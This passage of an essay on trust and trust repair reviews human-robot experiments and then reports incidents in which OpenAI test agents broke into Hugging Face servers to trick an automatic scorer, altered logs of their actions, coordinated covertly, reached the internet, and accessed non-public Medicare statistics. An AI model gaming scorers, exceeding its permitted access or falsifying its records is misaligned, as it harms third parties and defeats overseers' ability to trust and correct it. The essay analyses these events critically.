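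The robot also never paid the compensation it offered. It offered to find extra coins or give up some of its points, but in the next round it found nothing or kept everything again, so participants saw it break its offer three times. In Bottom and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the partner's offers of amends were real and helped repair cooperation. It is therefore surprising that the offer did so well for the incompetent robot. Participants may have thought it was at least trying.

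The experiment gives little support to the idea that apologies suit failures of competence and denials suit failures of integrity. Nagy found no significant evidence that the best message depended on the kind of breach. After the selfish breach, average willingness to work with the robot again was higher following a denial (3.07) than an apology (1.77), which fits the idea. But the group that heard the selfish robot's denial had shrunk from 21 people to 14, a larger share than any other group lost.

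The people Nagy excluded included those who misremembered what the robot had done in the last two rounds. Some of them may simply have believed the robot's denial. If so, excluding them would make denial look less effective than it was.

*Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, tested the question in a laboratory. Integrity violations again reduced moral trust more, while competence violations affected performance trust. Denial made people more uncomfortable than apology or compensation did, after either kind of breach. Apologies worked better on people who were generally inclined to trust. De Graaf also supervised Nagy's thesis, so the two studies come from the same research group.

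In another experiment, forty teams each had two people and an autonomous teammate. The teammate acted ethically or unethically in each of three missions, then apologised or denied wrongdoing. Unethical behaviour lowered people's trust in the teammate and in the whole team, and neither apologies nor denials restored it. Teams with an unethical teammate scored no worse than the others and finished faster, so good results evidently did not prevent the loss of trust in the teammate.

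This is stronger evidence that people care how a machine behaves than that they can't forgive it for behaving badly. The unethical teammate did something wrong in every mission, and Pepper kept failing or cheating until the game ended, so neither experiment let people judge a sustained period of good behaviour.

### A weak sensor and a deliberate risk

Kox and colleagues point out that a robot that wants coins for itself is also rather unrealistic, because robots have no use for money. They think a more likely problem is a robot that puts its team's goal above one person's safety. They studied this problem with 44 students, mostly Dutch, who carried out two simulated military missions behind a guide that could detect explosives. For half the students the guide was a virtual human soldier, and for the rest it was a virtual four-legged robot.

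Early in each mission, the guide steered the student around an explosive. Later, another went off a few metres ahead, which startled the student but did no harm. In one mission, the guide then said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route, knowing the danger, because they were losing time. The students rated the guide on five-point scales at three moments.

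| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Before people knew what had caused the explosion, it lowered the guide's perceived ability more than its perceived benevolence or integrity. After the guide blamed its sensor, perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, and perceived ability partly recovered. After the guide admitted choosing the risk, perceived ability rose somewhat, perceived integrity barely changed, and perceived benevolence fell further.

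The students' views of the guide's integrity and benevolence changed differently because the guide had followed a defensible principle. Their instructions were to search the area both thoroughly and quickly, so a guide that hurried was serving the mission. The students seem to have concluded that it cared too little about them, not that it had bad principles. Kox and colleagues suggest that trained soldiers might have reacted less strongly because they may be more used to putting the mission first. In that case, the same choice would damage trust less among people who share the guide's priorities.

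The guide's perceived ability partly recovered after an admitted technical failure, which surprised the researchers. Some students apparently separated the guide from its equipment. One wrote that the human guide "trusted his device", and another that the robot based its decisions on what its sensors detected. In Tomlinson and Mayer's terms, these students placed the cause outside the guide, even though a robot's sensors are part of the robot.

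However, the comparison between error and choice has an important flaw. The guide took responsibility when it blamed its sensor ("I failed to advise you correctly"), which made that explanation sound like an apology. When it described its choice, it acknowledged the danger but admitted no fault. Students may have reacted to the missing admission as well as to the choice. In a fairer test, the guide would admit fault in both cases, for instance by adding to the choice explanation that it had been wrong to put speed first.

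Players' renewed trust in Webb and colleagues' firefighting robot suggests that admitting a choice does not always make matters worse. The robot refused to help because someone had to get out of the building, a reason most people would accept, whereas the guide's reason was that time mattered more than the student's safety. An explanation reveals the priority behind a choice, so whether it repairs trust probably depends on whether people find that priority acceptable.

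Students also liked the guide less when it had chosen the risk than when it had made an error, but they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission. They could not show distrust through their actions, because their instructions were to stay close to the guide throughout.

### Whether people judge humans and robots alike

Kox and colleagues expected students to forgive a human's errors more readily than a robot's, and a robot's choices more readily than a human's. They found no significant difference. After the guide admitted taking a deliberate risk, for example, the average benevolence score was 2.7 for both the human and the robot.

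*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) found the pattern that Kox and colleagues had expected. The study paired people with a human or a robot that committed a violation of ability, benevolence or integrity. Ability violations reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot, while integrity or benevolence violations reduced them more when the partner was human. People also had more negative feelings overall with a human partner. These results suggest that people hold machines to moral standards, but less strictly than they hold each other.

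The two studies may not conflict, because Alarcon and colleagues measured feelings while Kox and colleagues measured beliefs. Someone can be furious with a coworker who breaks a promise and only irritated by a robot that does the same, but stop relying on both. Anger may also depend on thinking that the offender could understand the harm, which people would more readily assume about a human.

The experiment with the guides was also not well suited to finding a difference. It had only 22 students in each group, and both guides were game characters that the students could hear but not answer. The human guide scored 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness and the robot scored 2.2, so the students may have seen the two guides as much the same.

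Alarcon and colleagues also found that violations of ability had stronger effects on negative feelings than violations of integrity did, which counts against the idea that moral breaches always hurt more. In Nagy's game, the two breaches caused participants equal losses, and the selfish one did more damage to moral trust and to willingness to work together again. People may well be more upset by a failure of skill than by a moral lapse when the failure causes a greater loss or more frustration.

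Other research suggests that people apply different moral standards to machines. Kox and colleagues describe an experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless a human or robot diverts it towards a smaller group. Participants blamed humans for diverting it and robots for failing to. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded from similar experiments that people judge humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by the results. Even so, a good result may not be enough for users to forgive a robot's ruthless choice. Among the forty teams, the unethical teammate lost trust without lowering the team's score.

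It is also unclear how much of a mind people have to see in a machine before they judge it morally. Nagy's participants saw little of one in Pepper, with no group giving it an average above 3.10 on a seven-point scale of human traits such as curiosity and jealousy, yet they rated it much lower when it kept its coins. One participant found it "mildly annoying" to rate the emotions or intentions of something programmed for a task. Such a person might call a robot dishonest and mean only that its actions didn't match its messages, without blaming it.

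People might also be blaming the robot's designers. Kox and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that a robot's apparent intentions are really those of its designers, and they warn that people may judge either the robot or the designers. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that engineers had set the guide to put speed first, and others that it had learned to do so from experience. If only the first group came to distrust the engineers' other robots, participants who rated "the robot" would have been partly rating its makers.

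### Robots that adopt a person's priorities

If people lose trust in a machine because it has the wrong priorities, giving it the right ones should help. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, using a simulated search for threats. At each site, a robot adviser recommends whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. The vehicle protects a soldier but takes time to deploy. "Values" here means only how much weight someone gives to the soldier's health relative to saving time.

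The researchers first simulated both the robot and the human. They found that different weights reduced trust when threats were common, but made little difference when threats were rare. A simplified version of their model explains why. Suppose that harm and delay are equally large, and that a person gives health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w. If the probability of a threat is p, she should use the vehicle when:

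p × w > 1 − w

A person who gives health a weight of 0.7 should use the vehicle whenever p, the probability of a threat, is above 0.43. A robot that gives health a weight of 0.5 would never recommend the vehicle, because p would have to be greater than 1. At a site that is probably safe, both would choose to go in without it, so the person would have no sign that the robot gives health less weight. They disagree only at sites that are probably dangerous, so if seven sites in ten hold a threat, they will disagree most of the time.

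This explains the simulation's result, but the result is not evidence about people, because the researchers programmed the simulated humans to lose trust when a recommendation turned out badly by their own weights. Their experiment with real people used only a high-risk task, with threats at 23 of 40 sites, so it did not test the claim that shared priorities matter little when risk is low.

In that experiment, 24 students each completed three missions with three different advisers. One kept its own weights and learned nothing about the student's. Another learned the student's weights from the student's choices but still based its advice on its own weights. The third learned the student's weights and adopted them.

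| Measure | Learned nothing | Learned but kept its own weights | Adopted the student's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Team performance (0–100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Students trusted the third adviser much more than the others. The second adviser had a model of what each student wanted but didn't act on it, and it had no significant advantage over the first. Bhat and colleagues conclude that adapting to a person's values helps when a robot starts with a poor estimate of them.

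The differences in team performance were not significant, but students thought they had performed better with the third adviser. Students could judge a recommendation only by what they wanted from it, so this result doesn't show that values mattered and performance didn't. To someone who puts health first, advice to enter a dangerous building unprotected is bad, however much time it saves. In a task with competing goals, a person's values determine what counts as good performance, so a long record of fast searches would reassure only those who care most about speed.

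The experiment also can't show whether a robot can regain lost trust by adopting someone's priorities, because each adviser followed the same strategy for a whole mission. Researchers could test this by having an adviser switch to the student's weights halfway through. They could announce the switch to only some students, to see whether the others notice the changed priorities from the advice alone.

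Students may also have trusted the third adviser simply because it agreed with them. That is harmless when the question is how to balance safety against speed, where the student is entitled to her own view, but it is a problem in matters of fact. A person who wants her chatbot to share her concern for safety does not necessarily want it to share her mistaken belief that a building is empty. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) cites experiments hinting that people tend to trust an AI appropriately, neither too much nor too little, when its values resemble theirs. But it also cites research by Carro in which users lost trust in language models that were sycophantic, meaning they agreed too readily.

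## What the findings imply for trust in AI systems and their developers

A chatbot flatters its users because of how a company trained it. Participants in the robot experiments usually knew nothing about the robot's maker, but people who use a real AI system must also decide how far to trust the company. Some expect this trust to come once AI is reliable enough, while others expect it to lag until people believe that AI systems and their developers hold acceptable values. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can only rely on AI, not trust it, which would make it a mistake to talk about its values at all.

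### Reliability and unfamiliar tasks

Older technologies provide the best argument that reliability will be enough. Ryan points out that people once had little confidence in telephones, trains and steamships, and now use them all over the world. This change did not require convincing people that the technologies had good values. The image classifier also supports this argument, because it regained some of its users' trust as its accuracy recovered.

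But a train does much the same thing every day, while people often give a chatbot tasks it has never done for them. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust in a technology naive when it rests only on the technology having worked so far, because this assumes that the future will be like the past. Someone who has had a hundred good recipes from a chatbot knows little about how it would manage her savings. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, add that an update can give an assistant abilities its users have never seen, such as making payments.

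Unfamiliar tasks are also the best argument for the view that values matter. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, make this argument about software agents that depend on each other. A partner's record says little about a situation it has never faced, but knowing what the partner cares about may still help. If you and your architect both value beauty, for example, you can expect a beautiful design even for a kind of building she has never designed. Their model combines the two sources of trust:

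Trust = α × (trust based on the record) + β × (trust based on knowledge of the other agent)

The weights α and β determine how much each source counts. Without a record, the first term is zero and trust depends entirely on the second. Chhogyal and colleagues calculate the second from the values that matter for the task:

Value-based trust = (values both agents share) − (one's own values that the other agent's values oppose)

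Suppose a user wants an assistant to be accurate, fast, discreet and law-abiding. The assistant's priorities are to be accurate, be fast and finish the task by any means, and the last of these conflicts with obeying the law. Two shared values minus one conflict gives a score of 1, so the user should trust the assistant a little. That seems too generous because the formula gives every value the same weight, and few people would want an assistant that might commit crimes for them, however fast and accurate it was.

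Chhogyal and colleagues also assume, without testing it, that sharing more values should lead to more trust. Their agents have explicitly programmed values, which other agents in the model can compare with their own. Chatbot users have to infer a chatbot's values from what it does or take the developer's word for them, so the argument works only if users can find better evidence of those values than the record they already have.

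### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Ryan lists five components of trust. The trusting person is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it doesn't. AI can meet these three conditions. The trusting person could also feel betrayed, and thinks the other party acts out of good will or a commitment to her. Ryan argues that AI cannot meet these last two conditions, because nothing matters to it and nobody can sensibly blame it. Some accounts treat trust as a prediction about what the other party will do, whatever its motives. Ryan accepts that these accounts apply to AI, but thinks they describe reliance rather than trust.

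He takes an example from Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, but the robot will not drive through a red light. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, since the robot was programmed in a way that meant it could not do otherwise.

Ryan was responding to an expert group set up by the European Commission, which had said that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. *Keep Trusting* reports that one member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Ryan's main practical worry is that if a fault in a self-driving car's decision-making caused a crash, the manufacturer could avoid responsibility by blaming the car.

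Others think that trust requires less. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On this account, an AI system's obligations come from what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Good will can make a party more trustworthy, but isn't necessary. *Caveat usor* (2023) accepts that some kinds of trust require motives that AI lacks, but argues that people also trust something when they stop asking whether it is working properly, which they can clearly do with a chatbot.

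Ryan restricted his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, because he considered general AI speculative. Today's AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks, are harder to call narrow. This doesn't refute his argument, since an agent can plan for days without caring about anything. But it changes what users need to know. A system without feelings can still consistently put speed ahead of safety, as some of the robot advisers did, and someone who merely relies on it has to know this to predict what it will do.

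The disagreement therefore has more effect on whom people should blame, and whether they can properly feel betrayed, than on what evidence they need. People can also still judge the developer in the ordinary way. Ryan allows that people can trust the organisations behind AI, and *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it.

### Competence and alignment

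Manzini and colleagues ask when trust in an AI assistant is justified, and their answer includes its developer:

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits its users' values and interests |
| The developer | It has the skill to build a capable assistant | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build one that fits its users' values and interests |

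"Alignment" here covers integrity and benevolence, so a user can justifiably trust a developer without sharing all of its values. She needs evidence that the developer's principles are acceptable and that it considers her interests.

One of their examples is an assistant that books holidays. Its user thinks of it as a friend who knows her tastes, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for it. The assistant could make every booking without a mistake and still not deserve her trust, and a more accurate version would only serve the airlines and hotels better.

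In another example, a developer trains a medical assistant on an internet forum where people without medical training discuss their illnesses. The assistant gives convincing but unsafe advice, which the developer never wanted. Manzini and colleagues class this as a failure of alignment because the assistant's behaviour does not match its developer's goals. One could equally call it a failure of competence by the developer, who chose bad training data. With AI, the same event can look like both a problem with the system's principles and a lack of skill at the company.

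All six authors worked for Google, which develops AI assistants. But they acknowledge that a developer's desire for profit can conflict with its users' interests, and that users will find it hard to tell when this has happened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and some may have no solution. Before the break-in, agents that were supposed to work separately used a file-sharing system to exchange messages and found a way onto the internet.

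OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the findings were published in August. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, and they tampered with the logs of their own actions. These findings make it harder to believe that the agents were just overzealous, as it first appeared. In July, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered what they were doing cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

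OpenAI also published some of the agents' reasoning about what to do. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered its goal. Another called what it saw on the message board "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. If human employees had acted this way, knowing they might be breaking the rules and hiding the evidence, most people would call it an integrity violation. Ryan could reply that a machine can produce the word "unethical" without caring about ethics.

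OpenAI's explanation makes the behaviour sound more like a design fault. During training, the model had begun trying more often to search for hidden files and probe the limits of its tools, and the training had then reinforced these attempts. In Tomlinson and Mayer's terms, this is a cause the company can control and perhaps remove. OpenAI has begun rewarding models for stopping when a task seems impossible. Whether people find this reassuring will depend on whether they think more training can remove a tendency that earlier training encouraged.

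Most of the evidence about the company itself concerns competence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For example, one team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not know what this meant. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

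However, a company can lack malice and still have the wrong priorities. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. If the company overlooked this gap, it was a failure of competence. If it knew about the gap and accepted the risk to save time or money, it behaved rather like the military guide that chose the quickest route past the explosives. It is unclear from OpenAI's account which happened, so a critic and a defender can agree on all the published facts and still classify the breach differently.

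### The Medicare portal

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents. In August it learned that one of its agents had got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports. OpenAI says the agent did not see any personal health records.

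Australian politicians objected to the delay as well as the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. Both explanations present the delay as poor judgment, which is a matter of competence.

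The dates give a critic some grounds for a harsher view:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | From 11 July | 18 June |
| Victim made the breach public before hearing from OpenAI | Yes, on 16 July | No |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI disclosed this to the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |

OpenAI admitted its role within about a day when Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. In another case, where the victim apparently knew nothing, the company took at least ten days. Someone who suspects OpenAI of bad faith will conclude that it discloses promptly only when others are likely to find out anyway.

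A defender of OpenAI can point out that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written. A company that wanted to hide it could have said nothing. The attack on Hugging Face was also recent and serious, while the Medicare breach was about two months old when OpenAI found it. The disclosure is some evidence of honesty, though the delay counts somewhat against it. How people weigh the two probably depends on what they thought of OpenAI beforehand.

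OpenAI's response combined several of the remedies that researchers have studied. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised and announced an Australian task force. OpenAI promised to notify victims immediately, even before it understands what has happened, and when it found another breach it told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. It also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for further incidents. The faster notice is good evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem if the delay was an administrative failure, but weaker evidence if the company was reluctant to admit embarrassing facts, because it was by then under national scrutiny.

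In November the Australian government announced that it would require firms to report such incidents and would create a regulator able to impose large penalties, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary. The new rule should mean that victims learn of incidents sooner. But a prompt report will be weaker evidence of a company's honesty, because a dishonest company that fears the penalties will also report promptly.

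### A model held back

A few days after the Australian breaches became public, OpenAI postponed the launch of a new model over safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Such concerns can be about competence or about something closer to integrity.

A model might overstep its limits because it loses track of its instructions during a long task, which is a problem of competence. Or it might register the limits and exceed them because that helps it finish the task, as some of the agents did at Hugging Face. How often a model oversteps doesn't show which of these happened. To find out, testers could check whether the model can state its limits correctly just before it crosses them, and whether it then conceals what it did.

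People can treat OpenAI's postponement of the model as evidence about the company rather than as a breach of trust. The decision delayed any revenue from the model, which a company that cared only about revenue would be reluctant to do. But Australian politicians were already criticising OpenAI, and another incident might have harmed it more than the delay. The decision therefore resembles an accountant's offer to have her work reviewed when her licensing board is about to order a review anyway. Observers who care mainly about performance may trust OpenAI more because it acted on its concerns before exposing the public to the model, or less because it had not made the model safe enough to launch on time.

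### Public opinion

If reliability were enough, people should trust AI more as it improves. An August 2026 survey by JWS Research, reported in The Straits Times, suggests that many Australians remain wary. In the survey, 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity, while 28 per cent were conflicted and 10 per cent unsure.

These answers don't show whether people doubt AI's ability or its values. One person may call AI a risk because chatbots make mistakes, and another because they work well enough that she expects to lose her job. A third may think the technology is excellent but distrust the companies. The survey also took place after the news about Hugging Face but before Australians heard about the Medicare breach. Repeating it would show whether opinion has worsened since then, but not why.

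A better survey would ask the same people every year how well AI systems do their tasks, how safe they are and whether the companies that make them act in the public interest. If trust and ability ratings rose together while opinions of the companies stayed the same, that would support the view that reliability is enough. If ability ratings rose and trust did not, perceived values would be a more likely obstacle. The survey might not distinguish these explanations if respondents answered every question according to their general feeling about AI. Germans' ratings of the European Commission's competence and its intentions were almost identical, and most people know even less about AI developers.

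### Felt and warranted trust

Surveys measure felt trust, which is how much people trust something. Warranted trust is how much trust the evidence supports. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that some use "trustworthiness" for a real attribute of a system and others for what people perceive. Manzini and colleagues add that even warranted trust can be mistaken, since a user may have good evidence for trusting an assistant that later lets her down.

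Developers can increase people's trust without deserving it. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that human-like behaviour can make up for poor reliability, and that people form emotional bonds with AI systems they know are machines. They warn that companies could use research on trust to make people trust products they shouldn't. Research on trust repair, such as the finding about announcing model updates, could be misused in the same way.

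A chatbot can appear to share someone's values more easily than a person can. A person who claims to care about the environment may have to give up flying to be convincing, and her friends will notice if she says the opposite to someone else. A chatbot can express concern about the climate to one user and scorn for environmentalists to another without giving anything up and without either finding out. Its agreement with a user is therefore almost no evidence that it will serve her faithfully, because a chatbot built to manipulate her could say the same thing. Developers could provide better evidence by publishing what they train a model to prioritise and letting outsiders test whether it does so when a user's interests and the company's conflict.

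Good behaviour in one setting can also be weak evidence about another. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Suppose a model does this in 10 per cent of runs without those protections and 0.1 per cent with them. The chance of seeing no incident in 200 protected runs is:

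0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

A user of the protected product would probably see no incidents, while 200 runs without the protections would produce about 20. Her experience gives her some reason to trust the product, but little reason to trust the same model without the protections. Conversely, what the agents did to Hugging Face is poor evidence that ChatGPT will do the same when helping someone with a spreadsheet.

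In this case people could at least compare the two settings. The problem is harder if a system behaves well because it detects that someone is testing it. Some of the agents reasoned at length about how the scorer would judge them, and altered records that a reviewer might have relied on. Such a system may be able to produce a clean log whether or not it behaved well.

For this reason Manzini and colleagues want evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside oversight. According to The Decoder, METR called after the attack for independent investigations to trace an agent's misbehaviour to its root causes and establish whether the developer's planned changes would remove them. The July investigation partly met this call. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to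 13 July. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omitted the exact prompt its researchers had given the agents.

Such evidence signals trustworthiness but does not prove it, and it also reduces the need for trust. Somebody who could check everything an assistant does would not need to trust it in Baier's sense. Manzini and colleagues think this is often appropriate, because people who cannot know the motives of those they deal with, and may have conflicting interests, should depend on guarantees instead.

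### How far research on people applies

Findings about trust repair apply more directly to developers than to their systems, because a company consists of people who can regret what they did, accept a loss and choose whether to disclose a failure. Voluntary limits will probably do more for OpenAI's reputation than imposed ones, as they did for the Japanese maker of musical instruments, and an apology will probably work better with real amends.

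People may react to AI systems as they do to other people, even where the reasons for those reactions don't apply. Participants thought a robot that kept its coins was less ethical than one that found none, and users may judge a deceptive chatbot more harshly than one that makes mistakes. But a chatbot's apology has no clear connection to regret, and the chatbot loses nothing by breaking a promise. A user who forgives it as she would a friend is responding to words that a developer can produce in any quantity.

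The diagnosticity model, in which one dishonest act reveals a lasting trait of one person, also needs some changes to apply to AI. Developers run many copies of the same AI model, so one agent's behaviour is evidence about what its copies might do in the same situation, whereas one accountant's fraud is hardly evidence against other accountants. The agent's behaviour is weaker evidence about what the model will do under different instructions. Even copies of the same model can behave differently. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack, while some others objected or left.

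Developers can change a model, whereas people disagree about whether human character can change. If testers confirm that retraining has removed a model's tendency to cheat, users have a better reason to forgive it than most people can give after lying. Retraining can also make a model's good record a poor guide to its future behaviour. Ten years of correct tax returns are a reason to trust an accountant because she is still the same person, but a chatbot's new version may have only its name in common with the version users trusted.

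Hardin's account of trust fits the company well, but not the system, which has no business to lose. OpenAI wants to keep its customers, so they have some reason to expect it to take their interests into account. That incentive gives bystanders less protection. Hugging Face was OpenAI's supplier and the Medicare agency was only running a website, so neither could count on OpenAI wanting to keep them as customers. A company could therefore have an excellent record with its paying customers and still give everyone else little reason to trust it.
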